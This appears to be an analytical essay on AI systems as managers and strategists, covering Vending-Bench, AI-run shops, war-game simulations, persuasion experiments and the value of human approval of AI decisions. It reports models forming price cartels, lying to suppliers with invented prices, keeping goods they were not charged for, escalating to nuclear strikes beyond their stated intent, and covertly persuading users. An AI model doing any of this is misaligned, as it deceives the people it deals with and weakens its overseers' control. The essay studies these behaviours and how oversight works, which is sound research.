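Opus 4.6 had already formed a price cartel in February, as Futurism reported, and Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, so whether a model colludes seems to depend on how its company trains it.

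Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one run it took the prices it had paid, reduced them by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged the lower prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that nobody had charged it for.

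Some of this looks like the power-seeking that Carlsmith describes. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. But the models were told that only the final balance counted, and plenty of decent people play ruthlessly in games. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also behave better or worse with real customers.

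Cheating doesn't seem necessary for a high score. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. But GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. An owner who looked only at the bank balance could not have known that Astra had been honest and Sol had not, which is a problem for anyone hoping to control a machine-run firm by checking its results.

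### Real shops and a café

In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It bought a lot of metal cubes after an employee asked for one as a joke, then sold them for less than it had paid. Employees also talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that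 it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. At one point it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius, but expected better tools and models to fix most of the errors. Andon Labs later put an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash in charge of Claudius, and discounts fell, according to IntuitionLabs. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines with total sales, not profits, of over $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). A machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went bankrupt after reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock.

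In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with an AI manager called Luna. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote, and somebody had to remind it, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Headlines in August overstated Luna's role by saying that it fired the employee.

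The shop was doing badly by September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises the account of a visiting journalist who found no customers and heavy losses, though Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* notes that the employees were content. An AI-run café in Stockholm had not made a profit by November either. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the model's running costs matched or exceeded revenue.

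These shops are a weak test of AI management because nobody ran a similar shop nearby with a human manager, and selling ten coffees a day wouldn't cover one barista's wages under any manager. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to advertise Andon Labs, and a shop that exists partly for publicity can survive losses that would close another.

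In the Vending-Bench simulation, a formula supplies customers every day as long as the prices and selection are reasonable. A high score is therefore little evidence that an AI manager can attract people to a real shop, or avoid giving things away when customers argue with it.

### Freelance projects and long tasks

Agents have improved much faster at jobs that someone else has already defined. The Remote Labor Index gives them real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

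According to the same announcement, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, roughly half of Fable's score. In the vending test, however, Astra finished with about 60% more money than Fable. Some of that gap comes from Fable's suspicions about the test, but the results are still a reason not to treat skill at projects and skill at running a business as one ability.

The METR time horizon is the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Most of the tasks are in software. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

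If that rate continued, the METR time horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after about six more doublings, or a little under two years. A model would still fail half the tasks of that length. A project of four such tasks in a row would succeed only about 6% of the time if the failures were independent and nobody checked the work in between.

### Why a long task is not a long-term strategy

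The METR time horizon measures how much work a task contains, whereas the horizon of a strategy is how long someone has to wait to find out whether it was right. At the dam, engineers might need a month to write a new flood simulator, but they could test it against records of past floods the day they finished. The board might decide in one afternoon whether to build a second dam, but then wait twenty years to learn whether it had chosen well.

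In Barak and Edelman's terms, a system that wrote the simulator would be short-term AI even if the job would take a person a year. Progress on the Remote Labor Index and on METR's checkable tasks is therefore progress in short-term AI.

Vending-Bench falls in between. It covers a year, and AI Engineer (2026), a conference, listed about 2,000 turns for it, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests it compared. But most decisions show their results within days, so a model that buys cheaply and restocks on time every week will end the year with a good balance even if it never had a plan for the year. CEO-Bench comes closer to testing strategy because research and reputation take longer to produce results, but its longest delays are still only weeks or months.

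Simulated years also pass quickly, so a developer could run thousands of them and reward a model for its final balance. This weakens Barak and Edelman's claim that nobody can train directly on long-term goals. But the model would learn the simulator's market, and the record of the real shops suggests that much of what it learned would not carry over to a real business.

### The AI chief executive so far

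The agents that did well in these tests bargained hard, kept the machine full and spent their advertising money where it worked. A human owner could understand and copy all of this. Nothing in the tests resembled the winning strategies of Barak and Edelman's AI chief executive, which no board could follow. One would expect this result if people with short-term AI could match an AI chief executive.

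These results are weaker support than they look, because nobody tested an experienced manager, with or without an AI adviser. The only human score is from Backlund and Petersson's beginner. The best models are also still improving. An agent that loses track of its own staff policy can't carry out a subtle ten-year plan, but better models and note-taking tools may well remove this kind of forgetfulness.

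For the delegation view, the important comparison is with an ordinary manager's wages. A simulated year of GPT-6 Sol's decisions costs about $104 in fees, less than many managers earn in a day. Anthropic made this point about Claudius, writing that an AI manager only has to compete with human performance at a lower cost "in some cases". Owners could hand over much routine management long before any machine was a better strategist than they were.

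A better test would give the same simulated companies to four kinds of manager: AI systems alone, experienced managers alone, managers with AI advisers, and simple rules. The advisers would answer questions and analyse data but leave the strategy to the person. The simulator should be new to all four, and the companies should run for different lengths of time, from a few months to ten simulated years. If the AI systems' lead over managers with advisers grew as the companies ran longer, that would count heavily against Barak and Edelman's argument. If the lead shrank or never appeared, their argument would be much stronger.

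Comparing AI models with human managers would take many more runs than the three per model in CEO-Bench. Distinguishing a bankruptcy rate of one in three from one in six would take about 100 runs by each group. At $265 per run, the cost of Fable 5's best run, the AI runs would total less than $30,000. Hiring the managers would cost much more, which may be why nobody has included them. A simulation also can't show whether the winner's skill would carry over to real customers. The last step would therefore be to open a few dozen similar shops, randomly choose which ones get an AI manager, and compare their profits after several years.

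## Machines and people in strategy and persuasion

Customers in a business simulation follow a formula that stays the same after a model has learned it, but real customers, rivals and foreign governments change their behavior when they notice that someone is predicting it.

Suppose thieves take water from the dam's two canals and the agency has one inspector. Records show that they choose the north canal 70% of the time, so a planner trained on those records sends the inspector north every day. Once the thieves notice, they always go south, and the planner's forecast is always wrong. The agency's safest plan is to toss a coin each morning to choose the canal. The thieves then gain nothing by trying to predict where the inspector will go, but the agency catches them only half the time, however good its planner is.

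A contest between two opposed sides always has a safe strategy of this kind, and a program can get close to it by playing against itself. With three or more players who can make deals, there may be no safe strategy, because the others can always team up. The best move depends on whom the other players trust and what customs they follow, which a program can't learn by playing against copies of itself.

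A planner can also influence people instead of controlling things directly. Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit what AI systems can access, but a planner with no connection to the gates could still get them opened by convincing an operator.

### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War. Its seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2021, researchers at Meta used self-play to train a program that was superhuman in a two-player version without negotiation. In the seven-player game, the same method produced a style of play that did poorly alongside programs that had learned from people.

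Their next program, Cicero (2022), therefore also learned from records of human games. It predicted what each player would do given the conversation so far, chose its moves based on those predictions, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. This is still some of the best evidence that a machine can plan well among people who are trying to outguess it. But these were short games between strangers, and a top 10% ranking is far below the level of chess programs, which beat every human player.

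### Simulated crises

Later experiments had language models run simulated countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which models ran eight nations for two simulated weeks and chose from 27 options ranging from negotiation to war. All the models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which two models led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both models acted simultaneously. In some scenarios, the side that was ahead at a deadline won.

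| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Claude did what it announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but regularly went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 usually held back, and its opponents came to rely on this. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had the same problem as the agency with the thieves. Its forecast fitted GPT-5.2's past behavior, but the approaching deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 stood to gain.

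The results for individual models are less certain than they look. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, a split at least as uneven as 0 of 4 and 6 of 8 would still occur about 6% of the time. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain some of the change. Payne found it alarming that no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. But every game ended with a winner, so a model playing to win had little reason to compromise. Real leaders can also prefer a bad peace to a war that kills them, whereas a model loses nothing in a simulated war.

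The models' choices also depend on things that shouldn't matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed what models decided. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne's games were all in English. Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

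Payne's study had no human players, but Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis without nuclear options. Payne summarises the result as models being "significantly more aggressive", but *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* quotes a weaker finding, that their responses "can be more aggressive". Either way, Lamparth's study compared what people and models chose to do, so it can't show which of them would have won.

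Even planners no better than people could weaken human control if they acted much faster. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, offers hypotheses about a world in which governments follow the advice of AI models that mostly compete against other models. Mazarr expects strategy to become continuous, with agents making dozens of moves a day to probe for an advantage. Even models that account for the danger of escalation could escalate a conflict by responding to each other's moves, and leaders might be afraid to step in because any pause would leave them behind. Fast correction can stabilize a system, but two fast controllers that react to each other can make a small disturbance grow.

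Mazarr based these ideas partly on trying out scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and calls the evidence anecdotal. He also doubts that leaders would hand over strategy completely. But human judgment doesn't always lead to restraint. In a review of the book that contains Mazarr's chapter, Alnajar quotes Jacquelyn Schneider's conclusion from war games and experiments that fear is "far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence". Claude's defeat on turn 12 looks a lot like the result of overconfidence, though machines may not get angry.

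To find out whether machines are better strategists than people, researchers would need to have experts, models, and experts advised by models play the same games against each other. Persuasion researchers have already run contests much closer to this than strategy researchers have.

### Machines against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI systems with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for one side, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who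 helped choose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
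| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

The machines' advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI system write at human speed and length, it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were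 false.

A persuader may not need a detailed understanding of the other person's mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 in a game where it had to persuade someone to make a particular choice. When o3 was told what its targets knew and wanted, it persuaded 66% of the human targets, but it would have persuaded a simulated, perfectly rational target only 17% of the time. So being hard to predict, which matters so much in Diplomacy, may protect people less against persuasion.

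### How long the effect lasts, and whether it happens at all

After a persuasive conversation, people's opinions partly return to what they were. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

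All these participants were paid to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life, giving 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots quietly argued against their user's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, compared with 0.36 for a single open argument about the same policy with people whose chatbots had been neutral.

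The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the stealth group had seen it mentioned, and Velez and colleagues had to add economic news and suggested topics to raise this to 60%. If the whole effect came from those 60%, it was about 0.057 standard deviations for each of them, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open argument. The comparison somewhat favors the open argument, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, before it could fade.

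This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change a whole country's views without people noticing. It is less reassuring about a planner that needs to convince only one gate operator, whose job requires reading its messages.

### Acting against one's own interest

The prediction about persuasion in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay covers only "persuading people to act against their own self-interest", not changing their opinions. They think trained people are already near the limit of this kind of persuasion.

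An AI model's effect on people's opinions is a poor guide to its effect on their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause.

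In the contest with expert persuaders, AI also beat professional fundraisers at getting people to donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person over the control group, while the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests like this, because people often give to charity voluntarily. In another experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants found AI advisers more convincing and trustworthy than human ones, but gave no more or less to charity after talking to them.

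The closest test of the prediction is a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and persuaders earned money for steering them to an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. When the assigned answer was wrong, people chose it 45.7% of the time if Claude 3.5 Sonnet was persuading them and 35.4% of the time if a human was. This counts against the prediction, since following the machine cost people money. But the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, the sums were small, and the quiz takers thought they were acting in their own interest. Claude's influence also faded over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' did not.

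Other tests lack a good comparison or enough people:

- Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. AI made them more willing to stake a bonus on an investment plan, but not to spend one on a food supplement. The comparison was with information cards, not human persuaders.
- *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a chatbot that promoted sponsored books. More than half of shoppers chose one even after a warning. But when offered $1 instead of the book, they valued it as much as shoppers who had chosen freely, so it isn't clear that they acted against their interest.
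- In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people chatted for a week with an AI system and a human operator, both using the methods of romance scams. About ten did what the machine asked and about four did what the person asked.

Critics think the prediction is already failing. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, usually won debates against people. It also mentions suicides linked to chatbots, and a man whose chatbot may have encouraged him to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The debate study measured only opinions. The suicides are a serious reason to worry about what chatbots can do to vulnerable people, but they don't show how much the chatbots contributed or whether a skilled person would have had more influence.

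No large experiment has compared AI with trained persuaders at getting people to act against their own interests, so nobody has yet refuted Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as they worded it. Their reasoning looks much weaker, because they think human slowness matters in few real tasks, and machines seem to get their edge in written persuasion from speed and volume. World-champion debaters also changed opinions much less than is possible.

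A decisive experiment would give each participant £100 and let them either keep it or give up part of it for nothing of value. AI systems, experienced salespeople, and teams of salespeople with simple tools would each try to talk participants into the worse choice. The amount at stake would vary from £1 to £100, and some participants would know exactly what they stood to lose, which would separate persuasion from deception. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers can't ethically cause real harm, so the organisers would have to return any losses afterwards without telling participants in advance. Telling a 15% success rate from a 10% one would take about 700 participants per group. If AI kept a clear lead over the teams at the highest stakes, the prediction would be false. If its lead shrank to nothing as the stakes rose, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the kind of persuasion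 that matters most for control.

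## Whether human approval helps when the machine decides better

A common plan for controlling a machine that decides better than people is to have a person approve each decision. The person may catch a mistake, but may also reject a correct decision. As the machine improves, there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions to reject, so at some point approval makes the results worse.

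### How good the reviewer has to be

Suppose the dam's software chooses gate settings and an engineer has to approve each one. Whether her approval improves accuracy depends on four numbers:

- p, the share of the software's decisions that are right
- s, the chance that she overrides a wrong decision
- r, the chance that her replacement for a wrong decision is right
- f, the chance that she overrides a right decision

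She fixes a share (1 − p)sr of all decisions and spoils a share pf, so accuracy changes by

(1 − p)sr − pf

The table shows the result for 1,000 decisions if she catches half the errors (s = 0.5), gets 80% of her replacements right (r = 0.8) and overrides 5% of the right decisions (f = 0.05).

| Software's accuracy | Errors she fixes | Right decisions she spoils | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
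| 70% | 120 | 35 | +8.5 points |
| 95% | 20 | 47.5 | −2.75 points |
| 99% | 4 | 49.5 | −4.55 points |

The engineer is equally skilled in every row, and she stops being useful once the software is right about 89% of the time. In general, approval adds accuracy only if

sr / f > p / (1 − p)

Her ratio on the left is 8, and the odds on the right are 2.3 when the software is 70% accurate, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Each time the software halves its error rate, she has to become roughly twice as good at telling right decisions from wrong ones.

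When the software is 95% accurate, the engineer overrides 25 wrong decisions and 47.5 right ones, so the software is right in about two-thirds of their disagreements. An engineer who knew this would stop overriding it. The rubber-stamping that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about can therefore be a sensible response to accurate software.

### When a few errors are catastrophic

The formula counts all errors equally. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, so it makes 50 errors in every 1,000 decisions, and one of those errors would flood the town, which is as bad as 200 ordinary errors. The engineer has a 40% chance of preventing the flood, which is equivalent to preventing 80 ordinary errors. She also fixes about 20 of the other errors but spoils 47.5 right decisions. Requiring her approval therefore prevents the equivalent of about 52 ordinary errors, and it would be worthwhile for any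 flood as bad as 70 or more ordinary errors.

This assumes that her own mistakes are never catastrophic. If one in a hundred of her wrong overrides flooded the town, she would cause 0.475 floods per 1,000 decisions, more than the 0.4 she would prevent. Approval therefore works best for decisions where refusing is the safe choice, as it usually is with launching a missile but may not be with opening a gate during a storm.

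### Experiments on people and AI together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

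Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's help, they scored 69% and 90%. Adding human judgment to the AI therefore lowered accuracy by four points on the reviews and raised it by 17 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

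Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI and has a similar result. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI alone. Choosing the better performer after seeing the results also counts some luck as skill, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

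*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate s and f. Its ten datasets cover tasks such as detecting skin cancer and deepfakes, and the AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person at first disagreed, and people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of those cases. In another 13%, the AI was wrong and the person at first disagreed, and people kept their own right answer in 80% of those cases. Assuming that people who at first agreed with the AI didn't change their minds, people overrode about 45% of its errors and 18% of its right answers. Each question had two possible answers, so r was 1. By the formula, giving people the final say lowered accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points compared with using the AI alone.

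Berger and colleagues then simulated having a person and the AI decide separately. If they disagreed, a second person decided without seeing the AI's advice. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 points on average, but it required the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. By the same rough arithmetic, it is only as accurate as the AI alone. It also did worse than advice when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake. It would therefore be a poor choice where the AI's rare errors are disastrous.

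Results from medicine are similar. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with and without access to a language model. Their median scores were 76% and 74%, according to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, the clinician and the AI each gave an opinion, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than the teams. A more careful process may therefore recover much of the accuracy lost through human review.

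Some combinations of people and AI outperform either alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes simulated groups in which several doctors and several AI models together made more accurate diagnoses than doctors or models alone. Doctors and models tend to make different mistakes, which cancel out when their answers are combined. But nobody in these groups had to judge when a machine was wrong, which is what a human approver has to do.

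*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions alone and then in conversation with a language model. People were right 55.5% of the time alone, and GPT-4o was right 71% of the time. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 points, enough to beat the model. People improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer alone. In a second dataset, people received one-way advice from an AI. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. Approving a finished decision is closer to receiving one-way advice than to having a conversation. The benefit of conversation may also not last as models improve, because people can add much more to a model that is right 71% of the time than to one that is right 95% of the time.

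### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The figures for wrong suggestions are direct estimates of s times r. The engineer at the dam, for whom s times r was 0.4, does about as well as the very experienced radiologists and much better than the inexperienced ones.

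Training people about AI doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases when ChatGPT's advice was sound, and in 76.1% when the researchers had planted errors in its advice on three of the six cases. Only half the cases had errors, so accuracy in those cases probably fell by about twice the overall gap of 14 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

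Citations can make a wrong answer harder to resist. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, showed 46 dermatology physicians an AI answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the AI was wrong and its sources didn't seem to support it, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept the right one in only 8 of 23 cases. If a system gets better at finding plausible support for its answers, people could therefore reject a smaller share of its wrong answers, even as it makes fewer mistakes.

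People can also trust a machine too little, which raises f. At a conference summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described an experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed 78% of them, but seeing its results did not improve their performance on average, because they gave those results too little weight. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people guided by a lie-detection model that was 90% accurate were only 76% accurate themselves.

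Both problems appear in working clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya. The AI made harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of these reached the final notes, so clinicians kept out about 42%. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial, provides a rough estimate of f. Experts rated 918 of 1,000 AI outputs as safe and appropriate, but clinicians did not follow 232 of the 1,000. At least 150 of those 232 must have been safe and appropriate, so f is at least 16%. Clinicians may have had good reasons in some cases, but the experts considered 72% of all the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

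Human approval can work better when people are shown how reliable the machine's advice is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice that was wrong in half the cases. Telling them how accurate ChatGPT usually is and adding a traffic-light rating for each case raised their scores by 7.6 points. However, three other language models produced the ratings, so part of the improvement came from those models' checks on the advice.

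Hiding the machine's verdict may also help. In fact-checking experiments described in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people saw only the evidence an AI had gathered. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not fall when it was wrong.

### How chess teams lost their edge

In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a chess program. They chose their own moves and used the programs to avoid blunders. Later tournaments let people and programs enter in any combination, and in 2005 two amateurs who were expert at using chess software won an event that grandmasters had also entered.

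By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others struggled to see any major advantage in adding a person to a chess program. In a large tournament in 2017, a program playing alone came first and the best human-machine team came third. One tournament is weak evidence, and Kasparov said that year that a team with the right operator could still beat the best programs. But the trend is what the formula predicts, because when a program makes few errors, most of the moves overridden by a player who sees less far ahead will be good ones.

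Chess is an unusually hard case for the reviewer because the program has all the information about the position that the player has. The dam's engineer, however, may have heard that workers are repairing a bridge in the riverbed, which the gauges don't measure. A reviewer with information like this can catch errors that come from missing information rather than poor planning, but only until somebody gives the software the same information.

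### Speed, volume and long plans

Approval takes time even when the reviewer is right. The speed-limit signs near Nashville require 134 decisions a minute. If a person needed ten seconds to review each one, the highway would need 23 reviewers on duty at all times. Chin and colleagues count how often someone can intervene as part of requisite variety, so a reviewer who is too slow loses some control even if her judgment is perfect.

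Reviewing many decisions also makes it harder to pay attention. If the system is 99% accurate, the engineer would have to read 1,000 gate settings to see ten errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people are most prone to follow a wrong machine when the volume of decisions is high. Careful reviewers also save little time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed only about 8% of the text in AI drafts, but they still had to verify all of it because they were responsible for the result.

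With long plans, a reviewer who looks only at the result can also miss dangerous steps along the way. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital cases in stages and had AI systems decide at each stage using only the information available by then. In cases from one hospital, 55% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. In two other sets of cases, the figures were 40% and 76%. No patient received these treatments, so physicians and an AI judge estimated the harm that could have followed.

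Reviewing each step is difficult because a good plan can contain steps that look bad. In chess, a reviewer can't simply reject or approve every queen sacrifice, because some win games and others are blunders. With a ten-year business strategy, nobody can tell which of the bad-looking steps are mistakes until it is too late for the reviewer to help.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after a reviewer objects. The system fixed the error 24.8% of the time when the reviewer only rejected the decision and told it to reconsider, and 73.6% of the time when the reviewer explained the problem and gave the right action. In the dam example, an engineer who could only press "reject" might have an r of 0.25 instead of 0.8, which would reduce her contribution at 70% accuracy from 8.5 points to 0.25 points. However, a new potentially unsafe decision soon followed 30% of detailed corrections,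 compared with 20% of bare rejections.

### Where checking is easier than planning

Review works much better when people can test a plan, even if they couldn't have devised it. Nobody could check every possible schedule for a year at the dam to find the best one, but engineers can run any one schedule through a flood simulator in minutes. If the simulator is accurate, this check catches nearly every schedule that would flood the town (s near 1) and rejects almost none that would not (f near 0), so it helps however good the software gets.

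Narayanan and Kapoor note in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that developers already check AI-written code with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. People then have to review the specification instead of every line of code. But a proof covers only what the specification includes, and the board can't use a flood simulator to decide whether farmers should get more water than the power station. These checks can ensure that a plan stays within the rules, but they are little help in judging whether a strategy is wise.

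### Alternatives to approving every decision

Narayanan and Kapoor describe human approval of every action as only one model of oversight, "and an extreme one". The table compares it with four others. They are general designs for systems that make mistakes and are not meant to stop a system that is trying to evade its overseers.

| Form of oversight | Example at the dam | Works best for | Main weakness |
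|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | An engineer signs off each gate setting | A few slow decisions where refusing is safe | She also rejects right decisions |
| Audit | Engineers examine 50 of last week's 1,000 settings | Frequent or repeated errors | It comes after the damage |
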